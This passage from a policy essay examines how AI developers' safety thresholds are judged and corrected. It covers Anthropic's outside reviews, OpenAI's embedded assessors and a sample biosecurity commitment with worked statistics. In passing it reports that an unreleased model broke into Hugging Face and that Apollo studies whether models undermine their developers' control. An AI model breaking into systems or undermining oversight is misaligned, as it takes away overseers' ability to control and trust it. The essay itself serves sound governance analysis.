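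The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request reviews and approve reviewers, which gives outside review a firmer basis, although a review it requests may be private. The Trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare that a public report is significantly redacted. Requiring only one of the four to do so is a sensible protection against a miss. But the compulsory review also depends on Anthropic's own finding about the research threshold, which the Trust can't make.

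### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give the terms for Apollo.

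| Outside judge | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Formal reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | The report with almost nothing removed, and 30 days to comment | No confidential information, but otherwise free to criticise |
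| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, and must formally confirm what its staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

None of the OpenAI assessments tests whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Their findings may show whether safeguards are needed or whether they work, but OpenAI still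 decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold that triggers them.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm a conversation. These disclosure rights give OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

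An outside judge can be useful without catching every mistake. In the earlier example, a company that suppressed half of a judge's positive calls had a loss of 114. If outsiders get a share *c* of the suppressed calls restored, the loss falls to 28 + 86(1 − *c*), which is lower than the exact definition's loss of 76 when *c* exceeds about 44 percent. But a call is restored only if the company applies the safeguards, and publishing a criticism may not make it do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. Such legislation could at least stop a company from removing them.

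### Five ways to build in correction

A company can attach an exact early warning to a main threshold that people judge. Google DeepMind's alerts work this way, as did Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomous work. Such warnings also correct a bias in thresholds that describe a complete attack, since one missing piece of evidence can lead evaluators to conclude that a model falls short. Suppose an attack has five stages, and tests detect a capable model's skill at each stage 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the tests will detect all five skills in only 59 percent of capable models. A warning that requires at least four of the five would catch about 92 percent. It could use results that companies can collect, such as how long novices take with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct them. But if most warnings turn out to be false alarms, staff will start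 to ignore them, and may never judge whether the main threshold has been met unless the policy sets a deadline.

Applying safeguards when a company cannot rule out an ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, stops uncertainty from counting in favour of release. But "cannot rule out" is vague, and a company can apply it selectively. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated uncertainty about cyberattacks as a reason for safeguards, but not uncertainty about long-range autonomy. A company that applies safeguards by default can also go years without finding out whether its model has the ability. The policy should therefore specify what result would rule the ability out and when the company will next try to obtain that result.

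Few companies have written down what would show that a definition has failed. Anthropic did in 2023, when it agreed to treat a test as faulty if it triggered more than sixfold too early. Its Risk Reports must now discuss whether some past decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable in light of new information. Dangerous models that a definition misses are harder to find, because a model that passed its tests attracts no attention. A developer could look for them by giving a harder test to a random sample of cleared models. In the example, 6 of the 70 models that the exact definition clears are dangerous. If the harder test always detects dangerous models, checking ten of the 70 has about a 62 percent chance of finding at least one. A company that writes its own failure conditions can choose ones that will hardly ever occur, so outsiders should approve them.

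An expiry date stops a definition from surviving through neglect, as the bank capital ratios have. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy served the same purpose by requiring the company to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has not neglected its policy lately, having revised it four times in the 134 days after version 3.0. If a company could do as it likes once a definition expired, it could escape its commitment by waiting, so something stricter should take effect automatically until the definition is replaced.

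Finally, a company can promise not to loosen a threshold once a model is near it. Anthropic has made a weak promise like this about its roadmap, saying it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't reach them. A similar promise about thresholds would have kept the July 2026 revision from applying to the August Risk Report. But people may disagree about what counts as loosening. For example, Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons covers less destructive weapons than the old one but requires a more capable model. A freeze can also leave a company with a definition that everyone knows is wrong, so the promise needs to allow exceptions, much as the European Union lets a developer contest its compute threshold. And a company that expects a threshold to cause trouble can loosen it before any model is near it.

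### A sample commitment

The commitment below uses all five methods. It concerns models that might help novices make a known biological weapon, and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. An outside assessor keeps a secret set of 100 questions about laboratory problems and gives it to every new model three times before release. A score of 60 or more on any attempt is a warning.
2. After a warning, the developer immediately applies its strongest safeguards against misuse.
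3. Within 120 days, the assessor runs a trial with a harmless organism. It compares 120 novices who use the model without safeguards with 120 who use only the internet.
4. A panel that the developer does not appoint and cannot dismiss decides whether the model significantly helps novices, and publishes its reasons. It may answer yes on any good evidence. It may answer no only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in the success rate lies entirely below 15 percentage points. Otherwise, the result is unresolved and the safeguards stay.
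5. An unresolved result leads to a second trial of the same size. If the combined results still do not permit a "no", the model counts as having met the threshold.
6. Each year, the assessor gives a harder test to a random third of the models that produced no warning. The definition has failed if any of them significantly helps novices, or if the panel clears more than half of the models that did produce a warning.
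7. The commitment expires after a year. Until the panel approves a new one, every new model gets the safeguards.
8. A change that makes the threshold harder to meet does not apply to a model whose training has already begun, unless the panel publishes reasons for an exception.

Suppose a new model scores 57, 61 and 58. Its average is below 60, but the single 61 is a warning, so the developer turns on the safeguards. In the trial, 24 of the 120 novices without the model succeed (20 percent), compared with 36 of the 120 with it (30 percent). The 95 percent interval for this 10-point increase runs from about −1 to 21 points.

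Under a loosely worded policy, the developer could call this result statistically insignificant and release the model without the safeguards. A critic could reply that the model had raised the success rate by half. Under the sample commitment, the panel can't clear the model, because the increase might be more than 15 points. If the second trial has the same success rates, the combined interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. The model probably helps, though perhaps not by enough to matter, but because of the burden of proof it counts as having met the threshold. If the policy had used only the average increase of 10 points, the panel would have cleared the model.

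The developer may now argue that 15 points was always too strict and propose 20, which would clear the model because the interval ends just below 18. The eighth clause allows this argument, but the developer must persuade the panel before the new threshold can apply to this model.

The case also shows a fault in the draft. If the true increase is 10 points and the danger begins at 15, this was a false alarm, but the sixth clause doesn't count it as one because it includes only models that the panel clears. The drafters could fix this by adding a larger follow-up trial for some of the models that meet the threshold by default.

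The panel's chance of error also depends on the size of the trial. With 120 people in each group, a model that gives no help has about an 83 percent chance of being cleared the first time, while one that raises the success rate by 15 points has about a 2.5 percent chance. With 30 in each group, the panel couldn't rule out an increase of about 20 points even if both groups succeeded 20 percent of the time, and it would clear a model that gives no help only about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's acquisition trial used groups of eight to ten. A trial with 240 volunteers would cost far more, though several developers could share the control group.

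No clause stops the developer from withdrawing the whole commitment. It could sign a contract that requires another party, such as a large customer or an insurer, to consent to any change. But Microsoft and OpenAI were free to drop their AGI clause as soon as both wanted to, and a customer who wants the next model quickly might be just as willing to drop a safety clause. The other party would need something to lose if the model proved dangerous.
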